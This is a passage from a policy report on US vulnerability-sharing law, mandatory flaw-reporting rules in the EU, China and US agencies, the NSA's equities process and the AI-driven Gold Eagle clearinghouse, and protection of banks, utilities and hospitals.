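Sharing can also decline while the law is in force, since the law makes sharing less risky but companies still need a reason to do it. Global Finance reported that the government's automated system for exchanging indicators had 87 non-federal participants, down from 252 in 2020. Participation was already lower in 2023 and 2024, so the lapses in the law did not start the decline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, nevertheless found in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the law had helped federal and other organisations share threat information.

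If legal protection for sharing vulnerability information lapses, banks may be harmed more by other companies sharing less than by sharing less themselves. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, warned in American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* that a lapse would probably lead other industries to share less. Banks would be in particular danger if suppliers such as Microsoft or Google became reluctant to warn them.

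### The dispute in the Senate

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the information-sharing law. He wants it to include an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects to how the agency CISA, under President Biden, tried to influence the moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of conflating the agency with the law. CNAS reports that Paul has also tried to remove the law's liability protections, so the dispute may be about more than speech.

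Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law through fiscal year 2035, one of which makes no other changes. Trump administration officials also want a plain extension, even though the administration shares Paul's complaint about the agency's past work.

The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal of CISA 2015, but the Senate version does not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators on 1 November 2026 to include the renewal in the final bill. The Business Roundtable led the appeal, and the US Chamber of Commerce and associations for aviation, telecommunications and technology companies also signed. The groups argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack, so defenders had to share information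 faster. "That speed depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides," they wrote. Their members would welcome legal immunity even if it did little for security, but the speed of recent attacks supports their argument.

On 20 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a broader study of AI in attack and defence. Several of the experts GAO consulted called insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders who use AI. Better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 options for policymakers. The experts wanted a long-term renewal of the law, but the report does not mention that the law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

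The midterm elections have improved the prospects for a long renewal. According to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), Democrats won both chambers, so Paul will lose the chair when they take over. Matishak reported that Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, was expected to replace him. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law unchanged.

### A bank reports a flaw in a supplier's product

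Suppose a bank's AI model finds a serious flaw in payment software the bank buys from a supplier. The flaw is in an open-source library the supplier built into its product, so it is also relevant to a hub such as Athena. The bank reports the flaw to Gold Eagle through CISA, and then to the hub.

| What could go wrong | Law in force | Law lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sues over the report to Gold Eagle | The bank has immunity if Gold Eagle counts as a Homeland Security channel | The bank has to rely on ordinary legal defences |
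| The supplier sues over the report to the hub | The bank has immunity if it met the law's conditions | The bank has to rely on ordinary legal defences |
| A journalist asks the government for the report | The law exempts it from disclosure | The agency may have other grounds to refuse, but the bank cannot count on them |
| A bank regulator sees the report | The regulator cannot use it in proceedings against the bank | The bank loses this protection |
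| A competitor outside the hub alleges collusion | The antitrust exemption covers the exchange of flaws and fixes | The bank may have to show that the exchange did not harm competition |

The departments treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing, so protection depends on when each one is sent. Suppose the bank tells Gold Eagle about the flaw on 10 December and the law expires the next day. On 12 December the bank sends the hub an exploit and a draft patch. The bank's first report would keep its protection, because the law continues to cover sharing from before it expired. The material sent on 12 December would not be protected unless Congress again renewed the law retroactively. If the hub passes on information about the flaw, it must also meet the law's conditions.

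A lapse does not make either report illegal. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* that companies may keep sharing, but at greater risk, particularly when they share with other companies. It advises them to involve their lawyers, record their reasons and review their sharing agreements. This is sensible advice, but if the bank's lawyers take a week to review each report, users of the payment software may stay exposed for another week.

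The bank's contract with the supplier could restrict what the bank discloses, whether or not the law is in force. Paul Hastings advised companies considering Gold Eagle to check whether customers or other parties had restricted what they could disclose. The law overrides conflicting laws, but it does not clearly release a company from its contractual commitments. Telling the supplier first would usually avoid this problem, and the supplier has to update its product anyway.

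The law may not reassure every bank even when it is in force, as it was in July when Pape reported the lawyer's warning to banks about Gold Eagle. A bank may fear that an examiner who learns of a flaw will look more closely at its systems. The examiner could then find the same weakness in the bank's own records, which the law does not shield from examiners.

### Proposals and objections

The simplest proposal is to renew the law for ten years. In May, CNAS (2026) argued for making it permanent, with Congress overseeing it through hearings and amendments. Supporters of expiry dates want to force Congress to review laws that give the government access to private information. Privacy was a serious concern in 2015, but according to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone broke the law by sharing personal information. Daniel prefers to renew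 the current text for a medium term, to give lawmakers time to update it. He thinks there is a good argument that the current definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but he would add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers.

Any of these would be better than another extension of a few months. Companies need time to negotiate membership in a hub, connect their systems and train staff. They have less reason to start if the protection may expire before they finish.

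FDD wants Congress to go further and give Gold Eagle its own legal protections, comparable to those in the 2015 law. Ordinary vulnerability reports probably don't need this, since the definition already covers them. A new clause would be useful for scanning plans and information about AI models, and it could specify which Gold Eagle channel gives immunity. But negotiating new wording could delay the renewal, and opponents could add unrelated demands, as Paul has. Broad immunity could also protect a company that knows about a flaw and does nothing, so Congress would have to limit immunity to the act of sharing.

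Contracts are the third option. Wiley Rein suggests that the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle could provide some protection if the law expires or does not cover an activity. Private hubs can set confidentiality rules in their terms of use, and CNAS expected some sharing to continue under existing contracts during a lapse in the law.

But a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Athena's members can promise to keep one another's secrets, but they cannot stop an outside supplier from suing them or exempt themselves from antitrust law. Nor can a contract release a federal agency from its duties under the Freedom of Information Act. A large bank can pay lawyers to manage the remaining risk, while a small software supplier may decide it is safer not to join.

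## Compulsory reporting, and governments that keep flaws secret

Companies report flaws to Gold Eagle and the private hubs by choice, but the European Union and China require them to report certain flaws to the authorities. CISA can also order US federal agencies to fix flaws in their own systems. Governments keep some flaws secret so that their intelligence services, police or armed forces can use them to break into computers. Companies sell exploits for this purpose, but only a state can lawfully authorize the break-in.

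A government's power to require reports of software flaws conflicts with its power to keep flaws secret. A government that collects reports needs people to trust it with unfixed flaws, and they have less reason to do so if it also uses such flaws to attack.

### Three compulsory rules

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules | CISA's directive BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Suppliers of software and network equipment in China | US federal civilian agencies |
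| Trigger | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product | Learning of any flaw in the product | A known flaw in the agency's systems |
| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix | Two days | Three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, longer for others |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The industry ministry | No report on each flaw; CISA reports yearly on agencies' progress |
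| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, probably from December 2027 | 500,000 yuan (about $77,000) when the rules took effect | None |

### The EU's duty to report attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any software or connected device sold in the EU, wherever its manufacturer is based. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. A flaw is actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three steps:

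1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. It sends a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other protective measure becomes available.

If a router manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its product, it must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a patch on 1 October, the final report is due by 15 October. The reporting rules set no deadline for the patch itself, although from December 2027 another part of the Act will require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay.

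The report goes to ENISA and to the response team in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. In exceptional circumstances the team may hold the report back, and ENISA then receives only part of the information. One permitted reason is that sharing would harm a member state's essential interests, which could include an intelligence operation.

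Most AI-found flaws fall outside the duty to report. A manufacturer whose AI model finds 200 flaws in its own product must report only those that attackers are using. Published estimates of the share of flaws that attackers ever use range from 0.23% to 1.4%. The Act therefore does little to manage the large number of findings, but it could bring earlier warnings about the few flaws that attackers use.

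The narrow trigger for reporting also limits which flaws the authorities can collect. In 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that governments might use the reports for surveillance or lose them to hackers. They asked for a ban on using reports for intelligence or attack, but the final law does not seem to contain one. Manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a government gains less from them than from flaws no attacker has found. Other attackers could still use leaked reports.

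ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) examined the penalties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €600 million. On a plain reading, the fines apply only from December 2027, 15 months after the duty began, but no authority has confirmed this. Small companies can be fined for missing the later steps but not the 24-hour warning. Open-source stewards, such as foundations that support projects for commercial use, will have a more limited duty to report from December 2027 and cannot be fined.

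### The first three months of the EU platform

Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. Six days before the duty began, ENISA had not published the site's address, according to ComplexDiscovery. The platform opened on time but with several limitations.

The reporting platform is available only in English. Companies can't connect their own software to it, so an employee has to type in every notification. If the platform is down, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait. They may contact their national response team in the meantime, but they still have to file once the platform is back up. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so a researcher reporting an unexploited flaw has to contact a national team directly.

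The platform also miscalculated one of the deadlines. Its 72-hour counter gave companies 48 hours from when they submitted the early warning. If the router manufacturer had sent its warning at 10 a.m. on Monday, the counter would have shown the next step as due at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, 23 hours too early. The error doesn't change the legal deadline, but it could rush a company that is still investigating an attack.

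ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, but does not seem to have said whether the upgrade corrected the counter. In October it had added instructions for cancelling notifications sent by mistake, presumably because some manufacturers had sent them. There appears to be no public count of notifications, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. Until then, outsiders have little way to tell whether the duty has sped up any warnings, or even whether most manufacturers comply.

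### China's two-day rule

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A supplier must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. Under this rule, the European manufacturer with 200 AI findings would have to report them all, probably including most of them before it had a patch.

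Independent finders in China don't have to report flaws to the ministry, though the rules encourage them to. They generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore tell curl's maintainers about a flaw in curl, but probably couldn't send it to Akrites or Gold Eagle. Foreign clearinghouses will struggle to remove duplicates of flaws found in China if finders there cannot legally report to them.

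The best-known enforcement case concerned Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it to the library's maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation, as is customary in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports it receives with other bodies, and that some reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. Microsoft thought in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the new rules. That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a particular attack to a compulsory report.

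### CISA's orders to federal agencies

A 2014 law lets the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, issue binding directives to civilian agencies. Military and intelligence systems are exempt. Trump's June order gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives, and Binding Operational Directive 26-04 followed. CyberScoop reported that the directive required agencies to update their policies immediately and their procedures for common flaws within 60 days.

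CISA cannot fine an agency. Under the 2021 directive, agencies reported their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Under the new directive, CISA reports every year to the Homeland Security secretary, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. The budget office can put pressure on an agency head, but this is a mild penalty compared with the EU's fines.

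The directive has some influence outside government. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive does not bind contractors directly, but that agencies must review the contracts of companies that run their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that providers must adopt matching rules by 7 December. A commercial cloud company may well apply the same procedures to all its customers, since maintaining two sets would cost more. CISA also "strongly encourages" everyone else to follow the directive, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

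Short deadlines are risky because an agency with three days to patch a flaw has little time to test the patch. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cited reporting that linked these outages to the rush to patch. CISA reserved the three-day deadline for a small group of flaws, which should limit this risk.

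The EU and China require companies to share information, while CISA requires agencies to install fixes. None of the three rules sets a fixed number of days for writing a patch, and many of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still waiting for one. A government could set such a deadline for commercial vendors, but it would make little sense for volunteers, who could stop maintaining the project.

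### How the US decides which flaws to keep

US agencies find or buy software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, named after the competing interests, or "equities", that they weigh, to decide whether to tell the vendor. Until 2010, according to the security website OODA Loop, the decision belonged to the director of the NSA, which both spies on foreign communications and helps to secure American ones. The NSA then began to consult other agencies, and Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* describes how this grew into a regular discussion across the government.

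The White House published a charter for the process in 2017, which seems to be the latest public version. An agency that wants to keep a new flaw secret or disclose it submits the flaw to the NSA, which runs the secretariat. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five working days to object. If they can't settle a disagreement, it goes to the Equities Review Board, whose members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reconsiders each retained flaw every year.

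The charter lists four groups of considerations:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: what the agency could learn or do with the flaw, and whether it has another way to do so.
- Commerce: how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.
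- Foreign relations: how allies and other countries would react.

The charter does not weight these considerations, so two boards could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw. It also allows agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers to restrict disclosure, so a company that sells an exploit to an agency can write secrecy into the contract. The public doesn't know how often this happens.

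Very little is public about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure does not show how serious the rest were or whether the agency had used any of the disclosed flaws first. Jason Healey of Columbia University had expected the NSA to be keeping hundreds of flaws, but in 2016 he estimated, with "moderate confidence", that it was keeping only dozens, according to Fortune (2016). A one-page government summary for the 2023 fiscal year gave 39 disclosures. The board had first considered ten of those flaws in earlier years, so it does sometimes release flaws it has kept. The summary did not give the number of flaws the board was still keeping.

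In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes that Congress put the process into law, make it less secret, and make disclosure the default. The process currently rests on a White House policy, so a president could change it without a vote in Congress and perhaps without telling the public.

### The case for keeping some flaws

An exploit can give an agency information it cannot get elsewhere, such as a terrorist group's messages or foreign hackers' plans to attack American hospitals. If the agency tells the vendor about the flaw, it usually loses that access once the target installs the patch. The target may also work out how the agency got in. Police can face the same choice when a flaw is their only access to a suspect's communications.

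If the United States disclosed every flaw it knew of, other countries might not do the same. China already has a law requiring flaws to be reported to its government. Uren (2025) discussed an Atlantic Council report that compared the two countries' supplies of zero-days and suggested that the United States needed to strengthen its own. Some flaws also pose little risk at home, such as those in a radio that only a foreign army uses, so patching them would do little to protect Americans.

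This argument is much weaker for widely used software. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. After learning that the exploit had probably been stolen, it told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The hospitals could have installed the patch in time, so the NSA was not solely to blame, but they would have had years to do so if the agency had told Microsoft when it found the flaw.

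### What a flood of AI findings changes

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in September that so many flaws are being found with AI that the United States must change how it keeps them for offensive operations. Michael Daniel, of the Cyber Threat Alliance, oversaw the equities process as White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama. He and Healey did not treat offensive operations as illegitimate. They wrote that most governments conduct them, but that even the NSA's hackers considered some flaws too dangerous to keep.

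The flood certainly weakens the assumption that a secret flaw will stay secret. If other people find a share *r* of secret flaws each year, the chance that a flaw is still secret after *n* years is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

In 2017 RAND, a research institute, estimated *r* at 5.7% from a collection of about 200 exploits. A Harvard study the same year put it at 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws.

| Share found by others each year | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
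|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 60% (assumed) | 40% | 1% |

No published study seems to have measured the rediscovery rate with 2026 models. It has probably risen, since finders now often report the same bugs to Linux, and Anthropic and AISLE found the same OpenSSL flaw within 63 days of each other. However, widely available tools could find those flaws. The NSA may keep flaws that are more obscure or that work only in combination, and their rediscovery rate could be much lower. The board could run the best available models on the product before it votes. If a model finds the flaw, the agencies should assume that a foreign service can find it too.

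The process is also too slow for the number of flaws that models can find. An agency with a model like Mythos might find thousands in a few weeks, and a committee that gives each one five working days and then a discussion could not keep up. Willcockson's default would help, because agencies would need to argue only about the few flaws they wanted to keep secret.

Agencies can give up a flaw more easily when the supply is larger and they expect to find another next month. They may also need fewer secret flaws, since organisations take weeks to install patches and an agency can often get in through a flaw that is already public. But if each flaw stays usable for only a few months, agencies may want to keep a larger stock to be sure that some still work.

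Disclosure would not protect everyone immediately. The maintainers who handle Anthropic's reports would also have to work through thousands from the government. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to the growing risk from old, unsupported systems, for which a report may never lead to a patch. The government could reduce both problems by writing fixes as well as reports, and by telling operators of old systems how to protect them.

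### The NSA's part in Gold Eagle

Treasury had to consult the NSA's director when it formed Gold Eagle, and the Department of War, the NSA's parent, helps manage Gold Eagle, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The June order, as published in the Federal Register, does not mention the equities process or limit the use of reported flaws for espionage or attack. The government does not seem to have said which agencies' staff can read a report before the flaw is fixed.

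There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a flaw from Gold Eagle, or even that it can see individual reports. But people may fear that it could exploit a reported flaw before the vendor releases a patch. The NSA could also argue that a flaw useful to it should get low priority. Outsiders would find this harder to detect because Gold Eagle has published neither its criteria nor its results.

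The order's provisions on AI models add to the concern because they do not specify what officials must do with the flaws they find during their 30 days of early access. *Policy Pulse* criticized the order for not setting out how such findings should be disclosed and for making it normal to tell the government before defenders. The order provides for confidentiality and use terms that could limit how officials use these findings, but the government does not appear to have published them.

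There seems to be no survey of how many finders avoid Gold Eagle because of the NSA. An American bank that already shares information with the government may care little. A European cloud company or an open-source project with developers in many countries has more reason to worry, since the legal limits on the NSA protect Americans much more than foreigners. These finders can still report flaws directly to the vendor and lose little security themselves by doing so. But Gold Eagle then can't recognize duplicate reports of those flaws or warn operators about them.

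The NSA also has useful information to contribute. It knows which flaws foreign services are exploiting, and it sometimes discloses valuable ones it could have kept secret. In January 2020, for example, it publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates. Excluding the NSA altogether would deprive the clearinghouse of some of the information that private hubs lack.

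### A rule that could answer the worry

The 2015 sharing law already provides some protection. While it is in force, agencies may use information shared under it only for listed purposes, most of them defensive, though the list includes responding to threats of terrorism. A closer precedent is a 2020 directive that told federal agencies to accept reports about flaws in their own systems. In that directive, CISA promised not to submit those flaws to the equities process. The government does not seem to have made the same promise for Gold Eagle.

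It could do so, and add four conditions:

- The clearinghouse tells the vendor about every validated flaw within a few working days, and no agency can delay this.
- NSA staff who work on defence may see reports, but those who work on espionage or attack may not see them until a patch is public.
- The platform records everyone who opens a report.
- An inspector general checks these records and publishes the number of reports, the time taken to notify vendors and any breaches.

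The condition about telling the vendor matters most, because it works even if the separation inside the NSA fails. An agency that secretly read a report could use the flaw only until the vendor fixed it. The condition would protect abandoned software least, since nobody may fix its flaws. Congress could make the rule harder to reverse by including it in the renewal of the 2015 law, but the White House could adopt it as a policy much sooner.

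The NSA might already know about a flaw when somebody else reports it, and an inspector would need to tell this apart from misuse. Hashes of the kind Anthropic publishes could help. The NSA would give the inspector a hash of a dated description of each flaw it holds, without revealing the flaw. If somebody later reported the same flaw, the NSA could produce the description to prove that it had known about the flaw before the report.

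The vendor would still hear about the flaw, and the NSA could lose access to an important target because a bank had scanned the same software. Intelligence officials would probably object, but once a bank has found a flaw with a commercial model, the NSA can no longer safely assume that its adversaries haven't found it too.

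## Banks, utilities, hospitals and other critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, health care and banking, on which a country's security, public health and economy depend. Some operators of these systems use a capable model from an AI company to find software flaws. Some pay for fixes, as the banks behind OSERA and Lightwell do. All of them have to install fixes on their own machines.

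JPMorganChase finds flaws in software, pays for fixes and installs them. A town's water utility usually only installs fixes, and the person responsible for that may also run the pumps. Operators that find flaws or pay for fixes tend to hear about problems earlier and have some influence over what engineers repair first.

### How warnings reach an operator

Most operators learn of a flaw from a supplier, a government agency or an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), not from the person who found it. An ISAC is a body through which organisations in one industry exchange warnings and advice. ISACs also run workshops, share information with one another through a national council and help members respond to attacks, according to the State of Wyoming. The national water associations and research foundations set up WaterISAC in 2002, in coordination with the US Environmental Protection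 Agency (EPA).

Each sector also has a federal agency that oversees efforts to protect it, known as its sector risk management agency.

| Sector | Federal agency | Main sharing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Treasury | FS-ISAC |
| Electricity | Department of Energy | E-ISAC |
| Water | EPA | WaterISAC |
| Health care | Department of Health and Human Services | Health-ISAC |

These channels carried warnings about the new AI models within weeks. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* passed on an assessment that power utilities, telecoms and finance were the most exposed sectors. It added that water systems and pipelines faced a notable risk because they rely on old industrial equipment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, mentioned reports that three people had gained unauthorized access to the model.

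A utility's manager can learn from such alerts that the danger has grown, but not which flaws to fix. An ISAC can pass on only what it learns from others, and Glasswing's partners apparently don't have to share their findings with it.

### The end of CIPAC and the cuts at CISA

For nearly two decades, operators and officials planned together through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Each sector had two councils, one of operators and trade associations and one of the government bodies responsible for the sector. Another council worked across sectors. Participants could exchange information and agree on recommendations without following the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. That law generally requires advisory bodies to meet in public, which would make it hard for a power company to discuss its weaknesses.

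The Department of Homeland Security terminated CIPAC with a notice dated 12 March 2025, as CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* records. Operators felt blindsided, and many lost access to federal threat intelligence and security support they had relied on for a decade, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

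CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in the same year. It also stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments at the end of September 2025. That centre had been free for town-owned utilities but now charges for membership.

The agency has since begun hiring again, but Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, reported that it wanted people with broad knowledge rather than sector specialists because its resources were limited. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," acting director Nick Andersen told reporters. This is reasonable for a small agency that faces many kinds of emergency, but an adviser who moves between banks and water plants is less likely to know which of a plant's controllers can't be safely restarted.

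In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, according to CyberMaterial. It grew out of a working group that had advised the Biden administration and the first Trump administration. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reported that the alliance's biggest goal is to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis. None of the four founders is a water utility or a hospital.

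The government announced a replacement for CIPAC at the start of July 2026, almost 16 months after closing it. The new body is called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and appoints its members. It can have councils for single sectors, for industries that span several sectors, for regions, and for threats that affect everyone, such as zero-days.

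ANCHOR-CI's meetings are exempt from the transparency rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as CIPAC's were, although CyberScoop described the exemption as a key difference between the two. The loss of liability protection probably matters more to operators. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) says that CIPAC's protections let companies speak without worrying about regulators, and that ANCHOR-CI has none. Jennifer Lyn Walker, WaterISAC's director of infrastructure cyber defence, hoped for renewed collaboration but found the lack of protections "concerning" at first sight. The 2015 information-sharing law fills part of the gap while it is in force. It covers a company that describes a specific flaw, but less clearly covers one that tells officials it has nobody to install patches.

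ANCHOR-CI's councils advise the Homeland Security secretary through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). A cross-sector council would be a natural place for hospitals and utilities to argue about which flaws Gold Eagle should handle first. But the government does not seem to have given the councils that job or published what they have done so far.

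### Finance

Banks lost CIPAC too, but the largest could still reach the government without it. In mid-April, soon after Anthropic launched Mythos, the chief executives of several big banks met at the White House to discuss the danger. Anthropic executives, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, also attended, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Water utilities seem to have had no similar meeting that month. At about the same time, CISA, which is supposed to help every sector, had no access to Mythos, although some other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

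Large banks also have money, security staff and supervisors who can act if they patch too slowly. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that New York's financial regulator has recommended that the firms it oversees review their timetables for handling vulnerabilities and decide whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. The regulator has not specified how many days this should take. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, released a framework for supervising how banks use AI.

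Senior officials from four regulators testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December 2026. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reported that Representative Pete Sessions had raised public anxiety about attacks on government databases, and most of the answers concerned the regulators' own systems:

- Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said it drew on Treasury's cybersecurity resources, had hired a new security chief and a technology chief, and was taking a "critical eye" to its public websites.
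- John Crews of the National Credit Union Administration said its security audits had gone well and that its 2027 budget proposal included substantial further investment.
- Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said it was focused on protecting its systems as threats changed.
- Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed worked "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities.

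Only Bowman's answer directly addressed how banks handle AI-found flaws, and it contained no figures. The supervisors probably know how quickly large banks patch, because examiners can ask, but the public doesn't know. Gould's reliance on Treasury was less reassuring after the November breach at FinCEN, another Treasury bureau. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, cited that breach when she questioned how seriously the administration's regulators take cyber threats.

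Community banks typically rent their main systems from a few technology suppliers, so a supplier has to install most of the patches. This can help the banks, because one supplier can protect hundreds of them in a night. But a small bank has little power to hurry a slow supplier, and a flaw in a widely used system exposes every bank that uses it.

### Electricity and water

A power station or water plant runs on industrial controllers, small computers that start pumps, open valves and switch circuits. Operators expect them to last for decades. Installing a fix is much harder than updating an office computer:

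1. The controller's maker has to adapt the fix to that model. For an old model it may refuse, or the maker may no longer exist.
2. Engineers should test the new software on an identical spare, because a faulty update could stop the plant. A small utility may not have a spare.
3. The operator has to stop the equipment, usually during maintenance planned months ahead.
4. A specialist has to load the software and check that every valve and alarm still works.

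Claroty's *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination* argues that operators will depend for the foreseeable future on "compensating controls", which are protections placed around a device that nobody can patch. An operator can disconnect the device from the internet, separate its network from the office network, let it accept commands only from listed computers, or watch for unusual instructions. Claroty sells security products for industrial equipment, so it benefits from this advice, but the steps above make the advice hard to dispute. Claroty also noted that the White House had not explained who would test patches for industrial systems before Gold Eagle recommended them.

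Larger electricity companies in North America have to follow binding security standards. For the most important systems, a company must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk another way. If a patch comes out the day after a check, the company can take about 70 days and still comply. The rule keeps companies from forgetting patches, but attackers used the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, so a company facing an urgent flaw has to move much faster than the rule requires. The rule doesn't cover most local distribution networks.

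US water utilities have no comparable federal standard. President Biden's EPA tried to introduce security audits, but some Republican-led states challenged them in court and the agency withdrew its rule, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*. In 2026 an attack hit 30 water systems in 12 states. Texas Governor Greg Abbott blamed Iranian-backed hackers.

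Attackers have already interfered with critical infrastructure without needing AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* describes attacks in several states in which hackers disrupted internet-connected controllers and affected plant operations. The EPA says it found vulnerabilities at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked with the operators to fix them, often by tightening logins and access. Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems, and at 277 a year the EPA would need about 27 years to reach that many.

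Taking controllers off the open internet is probably more urgent for a small water utility than having a faster clearinghouse. AI makes that work more urgent still, because a model can find flaws in old controllers that no human researcher had studied. A controller that outsiders cannot reach is much safer, even if it contains dozens of undiscovered flaws.

### Health care

When a hospital's computers fail, patients can suffer within hours. In 2024, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, hit Ascension, a network of 140 hospitals in 19 states. Several of its hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. According to FDD (2026), studies of organisations hit by ransomware found that more than a third reported more complications in medical procedures. These findings are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of how much harm the attacks caused.

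In 2026 malware struck AnMed, a non-profit with four hospitals and more than 60 medical practices in South Carolina and Georgia. AnMed closed its imaging, obstetric and primary care clinics but kept urgent care open, The Record reported. JPS Health in Texas also had a serious disruption. Staff at both organisations diverted patients and switched to procedures for working without computers, according to HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks*. Neither account links the disruption to an AI-found flaw.

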